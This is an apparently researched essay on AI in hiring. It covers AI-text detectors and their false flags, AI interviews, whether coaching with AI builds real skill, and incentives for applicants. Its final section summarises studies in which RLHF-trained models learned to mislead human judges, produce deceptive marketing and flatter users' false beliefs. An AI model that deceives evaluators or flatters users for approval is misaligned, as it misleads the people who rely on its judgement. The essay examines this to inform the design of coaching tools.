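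Nobody has checked whether the admissions penalty for AI use leads to better students. Isley and colleagues had no data on how admitted applicants did later, and they measured officers' accuracy against an AI detector's results, not against applicants' actual AI use. Since AI use was almost unrelated to test scores, penalising it probably did little to select for academic ability. It may have selected for honesty, because these applicants had signed a statement that they hadn't used AI. A programme that allows AI wouldn't have that reason to penalise its use.

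### Who gets wrongly accused

Evaluators who distrust their own judgement can turn to detection software, but early detectors were unreliable for people writing in a second language. In a 2023 study, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English test. According to *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), the detectors flagged over 60% of essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, and less than 10% of those by native speakers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

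This is probably because many detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. AI tends to produce predictable words, and so do people with a limited vocabulary. But *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native writers of Czech used less predictable words on average than native writers.

Turnitin, which sells detection software, said it found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports this response, along with anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. Many application essays, including some in the policy programme, are short enough for the 300-word minimum to matter.

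Newer audits have tested detectors on texts from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used published abstracts. The research group Epoch AI used passages by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The table also includes Isley and colleagues' own check on applicants from before ChatGPT.

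| Audit | Human texts | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Manuscripts from 2018–2022 | From 0% to 100%, depending on which of 13 open detectors |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 | 0% by Pangram and by GPTZero |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages from before 2022 | 0% by Pangram and by GPTZero, 4% by Originality.ai |
| Isley and colleagues | All of an applicant's essays, 2020–2022 | 0.8% of applicants by GPTZero, 0.3% by Pangram |

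Whether a manuscript is flagged as AI-written depends heavily on the detector. In Park and colleagues' audit, six of the 13 free detectors flagged over 85% of the manuscripts and four flagged fewer than 1%. The audit had no native speakers for comparison, so it doesn't measure bias against non-native speakers. One of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

The company also had a professional editor correct a copy of each manuscript. The corrections cut one detector's false alarm rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 20% to 27%, which shows how arbitrary some detectors are.

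The best commercial detectors do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that only Pangram could keep false accusations to 0.5% without losing accuracy. A University of Chicago brief on the same research (BFI, 2025) reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others.

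A good detector would therefore flag far fewer honest applicants than admissions officers suspect by reading. At Isley and colleagues' rate, GPTZero would flag about 8 of every 1,000 honest applicants, whereas officers suspected about a third of the human essays they read. But an officer's suspicion lowers an applicant's score by a fraction of a mark, while a formal accusation could end her application, so even a rate of 0.8% is too high if she has no chance to reply.

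Good detectors also can't measure how much of the thinking in an application is the applicant's own. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract without seeing the rest of the paper. Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The instructions allowed more than grammar correction, so these figures probably overstate the risk for someone who uses AI only to fix mistakes.

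Still, an applicant who writes her own draft and asks AI to polish it, as Anthropic's hiring rules allow, could easily get the same verdict as someone who had AI write the whole application. People writing in a second language have the most reason to ask for this help. They may now be fairly safe from the best detectors if they write without AI, but still face suspicion if they use it to make their writing clearer.

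### Rules that applicants can follow

Shimabukuro (2026), in a blog post written with the AI model Claude, reports that the education company Kaplan surveyed 220 admissions officers at top colleges in mid-2025. Of these, 68% said their college had no policy on applicants using generative AI to write essays, 30% said their college banned it, and only 2% said it was allowed.

According to the same post, the University of Pennsylvania asks for applicants' own ideas, voice and experiences, and tells them that an essay isn't ready if they couldn't explain in conversation how they arrived at it. This is a better standard than a ban on AI wording because it allows editing but excludes invented substance. However, an admissions office can't check it from the text alone and would have to talk to the applicant.

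The public policy programme also went beyond its old rule by overhauling its admissions process in 2025, after seeing Isley and colleagues' results. Their estimate of the penalty therefore stops at 2024.

### Interviews by AI

Organisations began asking for letters and essays because few can afford to talk to every applicant. Software that conducts interviews removes much of that cost. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with one such system at micro1, a recruitment platform. The AI interviewer asks about the skills a job requires, follows up on the answers and sets a short coding task for technical roles. The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, and recruiters get a report that rates each skill.

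In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant either to recruiters who saw the interview report or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based match score. Both groups of recruiters chose shortlists, and hiring managers interviewed everyone on them without knowing which group had chosen each applicant.

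The second experiment added the AI interview to an ordinary hiring process. The platform received 36,838 applications for one junior engineering job, and the researchers studied the 34,493 people who had applied only once. They randomly invited about three quarters of them to an AI interview and sent the rest straight to a recruiter. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group.

| | Recruiters see the AI report | AI interview added to hiring |
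|---|---|---|
| Finalists in total | 140 | 70 |
| Passed the human interview, with AI information | 46% | 54% |
| Passed the human interview, without it | 29% | 34% |
| Gap in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 17.5 (1 to 34) | 20.0 (−3 to 43) |

The second experiment's main result is less certain than its large number of applicants suggests. The 20-point gap is a difference of seven people (19 out of 35 against 12 out of 35), and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time (p = 0.149). Adjusting for applicants' characteristics raises the gap to 26 points and lowers the p-value to 0.031. The first experiment is better evidence because both groups of recruiters chose from the same kind of applicant and only the information differed.

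Match scores had a ceiling of 96.5, and the finalists recruiters chose without the report averaged 92, so the scores could hardly separate the strongest candidates. Recruiters with the report chose people whose match scores were about 6 points lower but who were roughly twice as likely to have shown at least mid-level ability in every skill tested. We would expect this if many applicants had learned to match an advert's keywords.

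The interviews also showed that some applicants had listed skills they lacked. In the second experiment, the AI rated 21% of the people who completed its interview "Not Familiar" with at least one required skill they had listed, and 7.5% "Not Familiar" with all three. An outside developer checked 60 of the interviews and agreed with the AI on 96% of these ratings. Where they disagreed, the AI had been more lenient.

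Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1. Also, passing a human interview isn't the same as doing the job well. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) come closer to measuring job performance because they followed people after hiring. They studied applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines and randomly varied whether a person or an AI voice agent conducted the interview. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

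*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review that describes the latest version of the study, reports that this comparison covered 53,660 applications. AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, and more people started work and stayed through the first weeks or months. This makes it unlikely that recruiters were just too generous, although retention is only a rough measure of job performance.

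Recruiters gave AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores, but relied more on a standardised test when deciding whom to hire. They may have been unsure how much a good performance with an AI interviewer was worth.

Applicants may still get AI help during an AI interview, because those who answer from home can have another AI tool prompt them. For reasons like this, micro1 gives each interview an automated proctoring score, but Aka and colleagues don't test how much prompting the score misses.

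### What an AI interview costs applicants

Only 25% of the people micro1 invited completed the interview. Aka and colleagues estimate that these applicants spent a total of about 4,170 hours on it, and that recruiters saved about 78 hours. Applicants therefore spent about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved.

In Spence's terms, the interview restores a signal that takes effort, and that signal seems to have carried some information about motivation. Five months later, 21% of applicants who failed the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Neither group had got through, so the difference probably reflects how hard people were looking for work. Predicted interview performance, by contrast, hardly affected who dropped out.

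Aka and colleagues describe a less reassuring result from a 2026 experiment by Avery and others with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview for AI to assess cut the number who continued by about 53%, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. Strong applicants with other options may not want to spend 40 minutes talking to software before a person has read their résumés.

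Applicants' attitudes to AI in hiring depend on the situation. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that participation was about a quarter lower when people learned that AI would match them with employers. But in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, nearly 80% of the applicants who were offered a choice of interviewer chose the AI, according to Jabarian in Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*. Those applicants had already reached the interview stage, so the sample excluded anyone the process had put off earlier.

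### Letting applicants choose their interviewer

An employer can learn something about applicants from which interviewer they choose. Jabarian and Reshidi study this in *Choice as Signal*, using the same experiment in the Philippines. Chicago Booth's summary of their work, *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, explains that applicants choose the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger.

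Suppose a human and an AI evaluator each misjudge every applicant by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and applicants know which will score them higher. Choosing that evaluator raises their scores by 0.56 points on average without making them more able. An employer who keeps the old pass mark will hire more people, including more weak ones.

Jabarian and Reshidi used the experiment's data to model three cases:

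- If employers ignore the choice, applicants gain and employers lose, because employers hire more people of every kind.
- If employers take account of the choice and applicants don't realise it, employers choose better and able applicants gain, but weaker applicants lose.
- If both sides understand what the choice reveals, employers and able applicants gain slightly, and weaker applicants remain worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

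These results come from a model of how people would behave, not from employers who tried each policy. In the simulations, combining human and AI interviews worked best overall. An employer who offers a choice of interview to help weaker applicants would have to ignore what their choices reveal, which would make hiring less accurate.

### Supervised tests

An employer can also watch applicants do a sample of the work without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) gives a reason to think this shows something a portfolio can't. Two programmers may have equally good records of solved problems even if one used AI to understand the solutions and the other used it only to produce them.

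Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site, and identified those who had entered international contests that supervise entrants in person and prohibit AI. A practice record that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower rating improvement among ordinary users, but there was no clear link among contest entrants. The same kind of record therefore seems to have been a sign of different things in the two groups, and the contests' qualifying rounds may have separated the groups.

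The study infers AI use from patterns such as getting more problems right on the first attempt, which skilled people do without AI. The contest entrants are also an elite group. For an ordinary employer, the older research on coaching for supervised admissions tests is a better argument for testing applicants under supervision.

### Who the replacements shut out

Other replacements depend on whom an applicant knows. In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler argues that employers should look for signals that AI can't easily copy, such as recommendations, time spent meeting current employees, and an offer to interview in person. He points out that a candidate can send hundreds of tailored letters in a day, but having coffee with someone takes an hour she can't use for anything else.

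That makes these signals hard to send, but they also need to be easier to send for the applicants the employer is looking for. Suppose an in-person interview requires a $300 trip. A moderately interested applicant who values the interview at $400 will go if she has savings. A keener applicant who values it at $800 would have to borrow, and she stays home because the strain makes the trip feel like a $900 loss. The employer treats attendance as evidence of who cares most about the job, but it partly reflects who has money. If the employer paid for the trip, this problem would go away, but attendance would be weaker evidence of interest.

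Meeting employees over coffee is harder to make fair because it requires an introduction, time off and often living in the right city, all of which are easier for people who already have contacts in the field. The same objection applies to reputation, which employers on Freelancer.com came to value more after chatbots spread.

Newcomers can't always make up for a lack of contacts or reputation by offering employers some other assurance. *When “Signals” Boomerang* studied a freelance site where workers could offer a guarantee with their bids. Employers penalised those who did, with some reason, since these workers did worse on average. The penalty was smaller for workers with high reputations, so a new kind of signal may help least where the applicant has no track record to back it up.

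Recommendations can help newcomers if someone hands them out widely. Kessler and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young people a short letter of recommendation from their summer job supervisor. Access to a letter raised their employment by 4.5% over the following year and their earnings by 4.9% over four years. The letters worked for people with almost no work history. It doesn't matter much whether a supervisor used AI to write one, so long as she is willing to stand by it. The young people didn't need contacts to get a letter, because the researchers arranged it. When applicants have to find a referee themselves, those who already know one have an advantage.

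AI interviews may serve newcomers better than references do. Aka and colleagues used micro1's past records to predict who would pass the final human interview. For junior jobs, predictions based on conventional information such as match scores had an AUC of 0.62, and adding the AI interview raised it to 0.79. For other jobs, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The interview improved predictions more for junior jobs because résumés were less informative about those applicants.

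In the second experiment, the one-third of applicants who gained most from being ranked by interview instead of match score averaged 2.7 years of experience, while the one-third who gained least averaged 5.6 years. An interview open to anyone lets an unknown applicant show what she can do, if she has 40 minutes and a quiet place to talk, and if a recruiter reads the report.

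## Whether practice with AI leaves people more capable

An employer who bars AI from interviews, or tests applicants under supervision, judges what they can do alone. This gives applicants a reason to learn from an AI coach instead of submitting its work. However, a better application does not by itself show that the applicant has learned.

### Why the tool has to be removed

Suppose two applicants each score 5 out of 10 on a practice interview question, and both score 8 with a chatbot's help. A week later, they answer a new question without it, and one scores 7 while the other scores 4. The assisted scores combined each applicant's ability with the chatbot's contribution, so only the later, unaided scores show who learned something.

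A test of whether practice with AI leaves people more capable is most informative if the task is new, since otherwise they can rely on a memorised answer. The test also needs a comparison group that practised in some other way, because people may improve with any kind of practice. A delay between practice and the test helps too, because people forget much of what they learn within a day.

Yao turns the contrast between using AI to understand solutions and using it only to produce them into a simple model:

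skill = L(practice effort, AI use)

where L is a function that equals zero whenever effort is zero, and AI makes each unit of effort more productive. On these assumptions, AI speeds up learning for people who keep practising and prevents it for people who let AI do the work.

Many people would agree with the second half of that. In a survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, reported in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025, last updated February 2026), 79% said AI makes people lazier and 62% said it reduces their ability to learn. But the paper's experiments don't fit the model well.

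### Learning to write a cover letter

Participants began by improving a badly written cover letter that the researchers supplied. They then read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing: use fewer words, make reading easy, make the text easy to navigate, use enough formatting but no more, and make it easy to respond.

In the first experiment, the researchers then randomly assigned 2,238 people to rewrite another letter with an AI tool, rewrite it alone, or skip practice. The tool instantly revised any text to follow the five principles. Afterward, everyone had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI. Copying and pasting were disabled, and participants could earn a reward for doing well.

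GPT-4o scored each letter from 0 to 10 on each principle, and the researchers averaged the five scores. They also showed pairs of letters to other people, who imagined hiring a social media manager and chose which applicant they would rather interview. The table shows the differences in all three experiments, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference during practice | Difference in the unaided test | How often raters preferred the letters |
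|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool against practising alone | +1.01 | +0.38 | 54% against 50% |
| AI tool against professional editors | +0.76 | +0.20 | 51% against 51% |
| AI tool against Google searches | +1.03 | +0.46 | 51% against 47% |
| AI tool against practising alone (repeat) | +1.22 | +0.34 | 51% against 47% |
| Seeing an AI example against practising alone | – | +0.37 | 52% against 47% |

A difference of 0.38 standard deviations means that a random letter from the AI group would outscore a random letter from the other group about 61% of the time. When participants took another test a day later, the difference was 0.41. The AI group had also spent slightly less time practicing and typed much less.

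Scores during practice greatly overstated what people had learned. The AI group led by 1.47 points out of 10 with the tool but by only 0.48 points without it, so about two thirds of its advantage depended on having the tool.

People who practised alone scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who hadn't practised at all, even though they had received one AI-written suggestion for improving their practice letter. The difference could be due to chance.

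In the second experiment, 2,997 people first wrote a practice letter alone, then returned to improve it with the AI tool, Google, or one of 49 professional editors. The editors had an average of 25 years' experience, and each gave written feedback and a rewritten letter.

The AI group's lead over the editors' group in the unaided test may partly reflect the scoring, because the tool applied the same five principles that GPT-4o used to grade the letters. Raters who simply chose whom to interview preferred the two groups' letters equally often. For this task, the inexpensive AI tool seems to have taught people about as well as an experienced editor.

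In the third experiment, with 2,003 people, some participants only looked at the tool's rewrite of the practice letter, without typing anything. They finished more than two minutes sooner than those who used the tool but learned just as much, so the example was evidently the useful part.

Lira and colleagues credit AI's ability to produce examples tailored to each learner. But the example in this experiment didn't depend on anything the learner had written, so a printed page showing the letter before and after editing might have worked as well. The result also fits poorly with Yao's assumption that skill comes only from practice, although reading an example carefully takes some effort that keystroke counts don't measure.

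### A better letter or a better worker

One objection is that these people learned to produce the signal. They improved letters about experience that the researchers supplied, and nobody measured whether they could do the job. A nurse who learns to lay out a cover letter well will get better evaluations of her application without nursing any better. This is still gaming in the sense used earlier, even if she no longer needs the tool.

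The breakdown of scores strengthens the objection. In the first experiment, formatting, such as putting key points in bold, accounted for 46% of the AI group's lead in the unaided test. Easier navigation, such as grouping related ideas, accounted for another quarter. The lead was 1.10 points for formatting, compared with 0.28 for using fewer words and 0.18 for making reading easy. People can pick up a good layout from a single example, which may be why seeing one was enough.

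The objection is weaker when the job involves writing. A customer service representative writes to busy people all day, and the five principles are general advice on professional writing. Someone who has learned to write a clearer letter on their own may well write clearer emails too. But the experiments tested only cover letters, and in older research on test preparation, gains almost disappeared when people took a different test of similar abilities. Asking participants to write a work email as well would have been an easy way to test this.

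### Coaching people to comfort others

Conversation is closer to the actual work of a manager, a nurse or anyone who deals with upset customers. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 American adults each had three four-minute text conversations in which they comforted an AI partner about a problem such as a job loss or a parent's cancer diagnosis.

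Between conversations, about a quarter of the participants, randomly chosen, got personal feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. Others watched two videos totaling a minute and a half, got both kinds of help, or got neither. The coach wasn't available during the conversations, so the later ones tested what participants could do without help.

GPT-4o scored participants on three helpful behaviours (encouraging the other person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding) and three unhelpful ones (giving unwanted advice, talking about oneself and dismissing feelings). Compared with no coaching, the videos raised the overall score by 0.55 standard deviations, the AI coach by 0.98, and the two together by 1.26.

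These gains are probably real but smaller than they sound. The study equates one standard deviation with 2.9 points, but scores in the first conversations had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. By that measure, the coach's effect was about 0.7 standard deviations. GPT-4o was both the coach and the judge, using the same list of behaviours, so some participants may have learned what it rewards.

In a separate check, 150 human raters tended to prefer the conversations that GPT-4o had scored higher, which is reassuring on that point. Kumar and colleagues say that about two thirds of observers would prefer a conversation with an improvement the size of the coach's, but their own regression implies about 58%.

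How empathetic participants said they were had almost no relation to how well they expressed empathy. So the coach seems to have taught people to express empathy better without necessarily making them more caring. That skill may be much of what an employer needs in a support job. An employer looking for a caring disposition would have learned little about it from these conversations, even before the coaching.

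The participants also kept their own style. They repeated a full phrase recommended by the coach in only about 1% of conversations, and people coached only by AI showed no statistically significant increase in how alike they sounded compared with people without coaching. Four AI models given the same task sounded far more alike than the participants did. Coaching therefore has a clear advantage over having AI write the messages, which tends to make different people's texts more alike.

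### Rehearsal without feedback

Practising with an AI partner may not be enough to make people more capable. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 94 novice counsellors. Each talked to one simulated patient for ten minutes, practised with a second for 20 minutes, and then talked to a third for ten minutes. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could read AI feedback on each of their replies, with an explanation and a suggested alternative.

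Participants who got feedback became better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said. Their empathy rose slightly, but not significantly. Among those who only practised, empathy fell by 0.52 standard deviations, and in the final conversation it was 0.72 standard deviations lower than in the feedback group.

Both groups got better at avoiding inappropriate suggestions, by about the same amount. Louie and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. The simulated patients resisted suggestions, so the novices could see that the suggestions weren't working. But the patients didn't respond differently to empathetic replies, so novices without feedback had no reason to keep giving them.

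The software that classified the counsellors' replies was only moderately accurate, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. Still, the finding should worry anyone who rehearses for interviews with a chatbot that praises every answer equally. An applicant can't tell from that feedback which answers were weak, and she may become more fluent at giving them.

### Feeling prepared

Many studies of AI coaches ask people how they feel instead of testing them. In the empathy experiment, participants said in 87% of their reports that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o judged that they had done so effectively in only 9% of cases. The reports were almost unrelated to GPT-4o's scores, so they wouldn't be useful even after correcting for a general tendency to boast.

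*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of preparing to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. The researchers randomly assigned 267 people to use Trucey, an AI coach that gives advice and plays the boss; ordinary ChatGPT; or a handbook with the same negotiation theory as Trucey.

| | Trucey | ChatGPT | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
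| Usability (0–100) | 74.2 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| Change in sense of empowerment | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Change in fear of negotiating (1–5 scale) | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |

The handbook did better than Trucey, the AI, on usability and empowerment. In interviews with 15 other people, participants liked being able to see all the handbook's advice at once and return to it, whereas Trucey's advice came in wordy fragments. But they valued using Trucey to rehearse an uncomfortable conversation.

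Trucey reduced fear the most, but its lead over the handbook was negligible and its lead over ChatGPT could be chance (p ≈ 0.07). Duddu and colleagues never had participants negotiate, so their results can't show which group would have got the best deal. The handbook's result does show why interactive coaches should be tested against a well-organised document, which few other studies do.

Research on AI mock interviews has the same weakness. *Virtual Interviewers, Real Results* (2025) had 20 computing students solve one programming problem with an AI interviewer, then discuss how realistic the interview was and how it affected their confidence. The study didn't test whether they did better in their next interview.

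### When AI help leaves people worse off

The best-known warning comes from a field experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). As Yao summarises it, students with a standard ChatGPT interface got practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, but their grades on exams taken without AI were 17% lower. A teacher judging by the practice grades would have wrongly concluded that these students had learned more. A version of the tool that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the loss in exam grades.

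Yao also describes a study of programmers learning a new software library (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). On average, those with AI scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations still learned the library, while people who had AI write or fix their code scored far lower. But participants chose how to use the tool, so those who asked for explanations may have already been keener to learn.

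Evidence from workplaces is mixed. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. In a call centre, staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before it was introduced. Both comparisons are over time, so other changes, such as the call centre staff's added experience, could have contributed.

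Yao's study of competitive programmers provides much weaker evidence for the same conclusion as the mathematics experiment. Among ordinary users of the practice site, those whose practice records looked one standard deviation more AI-assisted gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. But among people who began competing after AI coding tools appeared and reached the supervised college contest, a shift towards that style of practice was associated with higher team scores, although this could be chance (p = 0.055).

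That would fit Yao's idea that the qualifying rounds screen out people who use AI to avoid practising, but the measure may not capture AI use very well. The change in practice style didn't coincide closely with the release of AI tools, and it was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct first answer.

### Which kinds of practice help

The table compares the experiments that tested people without AI.

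| Task | What AI did | Result without AI | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | Rewrote the whole letter | 0.38 standard deviations better than practising alone | Same session, and similar a day later |
| Comforting someone | Gave feedback between conversations | 0.98 standard deviations better than no coaching | Same session |
| Counselling | Gave feedback on each reply | Empathy 0.72 standard deviations higher than with practice alone | Same session |
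| School mathematics | Answered questions freely | Exam grades 17% lower than without AI | Same session |
| School mathematics | Gave hints | No such loss | Same session |

The tasks differ too much to compare the sizes of these effects. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, and two of them favour feedback on a person's own attempts. Feedback worked better than further rehearsal for the counsellors, and better than short general videos for the people learning to comfort others.

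Complete answers from AI helped with cover letters but hurt in mathematics, so it is harder to say whether AI should give them. Lira and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a finished letter shows how to write one, but the answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show how to reach it.

Another likely reason is that the practice AI replaced differed in value. Rewriting a letter alone for four minutes taught people almost nothing, so they lost little by letting AI do it. Students learn mathematics by solving problems, so those who let ChatGPT solve them lost useful practice. An applicant who asks AI for a model answer to an interview question may therefore learn something about structure, but she still has to work out which of her own experiences to use and how to explain them under questioning.

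It is also unclear how long the gains last. None of the three coaching experiments with positive results tested people more than a day later, and Lira and colleagues' participants used AI only once. People who use a tool for every application might learn more from the repeated examples, or they might stop trying to write alone.

A longer study of patent lawyers, also described by Yao, suggests that the effect of practice with AI may depend on the person. After three months of using AI, senior lawyers did better than a control group on a task done without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of their scores were either good or poor. If novice jobseekers divide in the same way, AI coaching could leave some of them worse off even if it helps on average.

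### Interview practice and real jobs

The strongest reported effect on employment comes from a simulator that doesn't use a language model. According to *The use of virtual reality and augmented reality in psychosocial rehabilitation*, Smith and colleagues gave 21 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder about ten hours of practice with a virtual human resources manager. An algorithm chose the questions, and the program gave feedback. Another 11 received their usual care.

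Six months later, the odds of having received a job offer were 8.7 times as high in the trained group. This estimate is very uncertain, since the reported p-value of 0.04 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 70. The review also rates the trial at high risk of bias. But the trained group improved in role-played interviews with actors while the others didn't, which makes some benefit more plausible.

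A 2026 review, *The use of virtual reality in forensic‐correctional psychiatric settings*, also links simulated interview training to better employment outcomes. *Exploring Vocational Training Interventions for Adults With Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes studies with autistic young people that report improved interview skills and sometimes measure confidence or anxiety. All these groups face unusual barriers in interviews, so they may gain more from practice than a typical applicant.

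No completed trial seems to have measured whether interview practice with today's chatbots affects job offers or performance at work. Some relevant studies are under way. AIR's *Helping People Land Better Jobs Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a plan to develop AI help with résumés and interviews at Per Scholas, a nonprofit that trains people for technology jobs, and to track how long participants take to find work. If every course gets the tool at once, though, it will be hard to tell how much of any improvement the tool caused.

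A trial registered in August 2026 comes closer to answering the objection about cover letters. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026) describes a plan to train a random group of applicants in AI skills and follow them through recruitment into the job. The trial also randomly varies whether employers use AI to evaluate CVs. The researchers will be able to compare the training's effect on who gets hired with its effect on how well those people work, though the training isn't interview practice.

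## Building a coach that improves substance

An AI coach can leave people more capable, but only if its developer makes that the goal. If a company instead trains its coach on recruiters' decisions, counting advice as good whenever the applicant gets an interview, the training will favour rewriting an applicant's paragraph about statistics over teaching her statistics. The rewrite takes seconds rather than months, and it may impress a recruiter reading her application just as much. This will happen even if nobody at the company wants to mislead anyone.

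### Training on approval

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what this does when people have little time to check the answers.

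The tasks were questions about long stories and programming problems. After RLHF, human judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but hardly any more were correct. In one version of the story task, judges accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before RLHF. The trained model sometimes invented evidence for a wrong answer, or wrote a faulty program that still passed the judges' own tests.

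Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) checked the code and found that the training setup cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model never received the story. When they supplied the full story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups, without human judges, and they don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

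For someone building a coach, the flaw is more useful than the original finding, because a judge who hasn't seen the story can reward only how convincing an argument sounds. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but hid the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. A recruiter reading a letter is in a similar position, since they haven't seen the applicant's work. So a coach trained on reactions to letters may not learn to deceive, but it has little opportunity to learn what makes an applicant better.

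In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when they explicitly told the models to stay truthful. Real recruiters may be harder to fool than simulated audiences, but an instruction to be honest looks like weak protection when the rest of the training rewards winning over the audience.

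A coach also has to please its user, who may think a weak letter is good. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. In their idealized version of RLHF,

chance of a reply after training ∝ chance before training × e^(training pressure × reward)

Suppose a coach praises a weak letter half the time and criticizes it the other half, and the reward model scores praise 1 point higher because raters preferred it. The share of praise rises to 73% at a training pressure of 1 and to 88% at a pressure of 2. Training can therefore turn a slight preference for flattery among raters into a strong tendency to flatter in the coach.

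Their remedy is to penalize agreement just enough to stop it from increasing, which takes 1 point of reward in this example. The coach then stays at 50%, so it would still flatter half of the people with weak letters. The penalty is a useful safeguard, but a coach also needs a better goal than approval.

### When studying pays better than polishing

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of divided effort helps show that evaluators partly determine which kind of coach applicants want. Suppose an employer scores applicants on a letter and a live task, weighting the live task by *w* and the letter by 1 − *w*. An hour spent on each activity adds the following points.

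| One hour of | Letter | Live task | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 2 | 1 + *w* |
| Polishing by hand | 2 | 0 | 2 − 2*w* |
| Polishing with AI | 6 | 0 | 6 − 6*w* |

Before AI, an hour of study earns more points than an hour of polishing if 1 + *w* is greater than 2 − 2*w*, so *w*, the live task's weight, must exceed 1/3. An employer who weights the two parts equally gives applicants a reason to study, because an hour of study earns 1.5 points and an hour of polishing earns 1. With AI, an hour of polishing earns 3 points at the same weights, and *w* must exceed 5/7 for study to earn more.

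In general, if an hour of polishing adds *p* points to the letter, the live task's weight must exceed (*p* − 1)/(*p* + 1). As long as polishing doesn't improve performance on the live task, some weight below 1 is high enough, however good polishing tools become.

That condition fails if applicants can also cheat on the live task. Suppose an hour spent setting up a hidden chatbot adds 3 points to it. Study beats the hidden chatbot only if *w* is below 1/2, and it beats AI polishing only if *w* is above 5/7, so no weight makes study the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a general test for this. An applicant can gain as much from 1/6 of an hour of polishing and 2/3 of an hour of setting up the chatbot as from an hour of study. The replacement takes only 5/6 of an hour, so she never has a reason to study. When polishing added only 2 points, the replacement would have taken 1/2 + 2/3 of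 an hour, which is more than an hour, and a weight between 1/3 and 1/2 would have made study the best choice even with the hidden chatbot.

Employers who rely on live tasks therefore have to supervise them. Keeping the scoring criteria secret is a poor substitute, because applicants can infer them from who gets in, and until then insiders have an advantage.

If a coach doubles what applicants learn in an hour, study adds 2 points to the letter and 4 to the task. The task weight at which study beats AI polishing then falls from 5/7 to 1/2, so an employer could keep using letters for half of the score.

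Real applicants won't all switch from polishing to studying at the same weight. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) proves that people put all their effort into one feature when each additional unit costs the same, but spread it out under a broad class of other cost functions. Also, once a letter can't be polished any further, an applicant with time left may study, or she may polish letters for other jobs.

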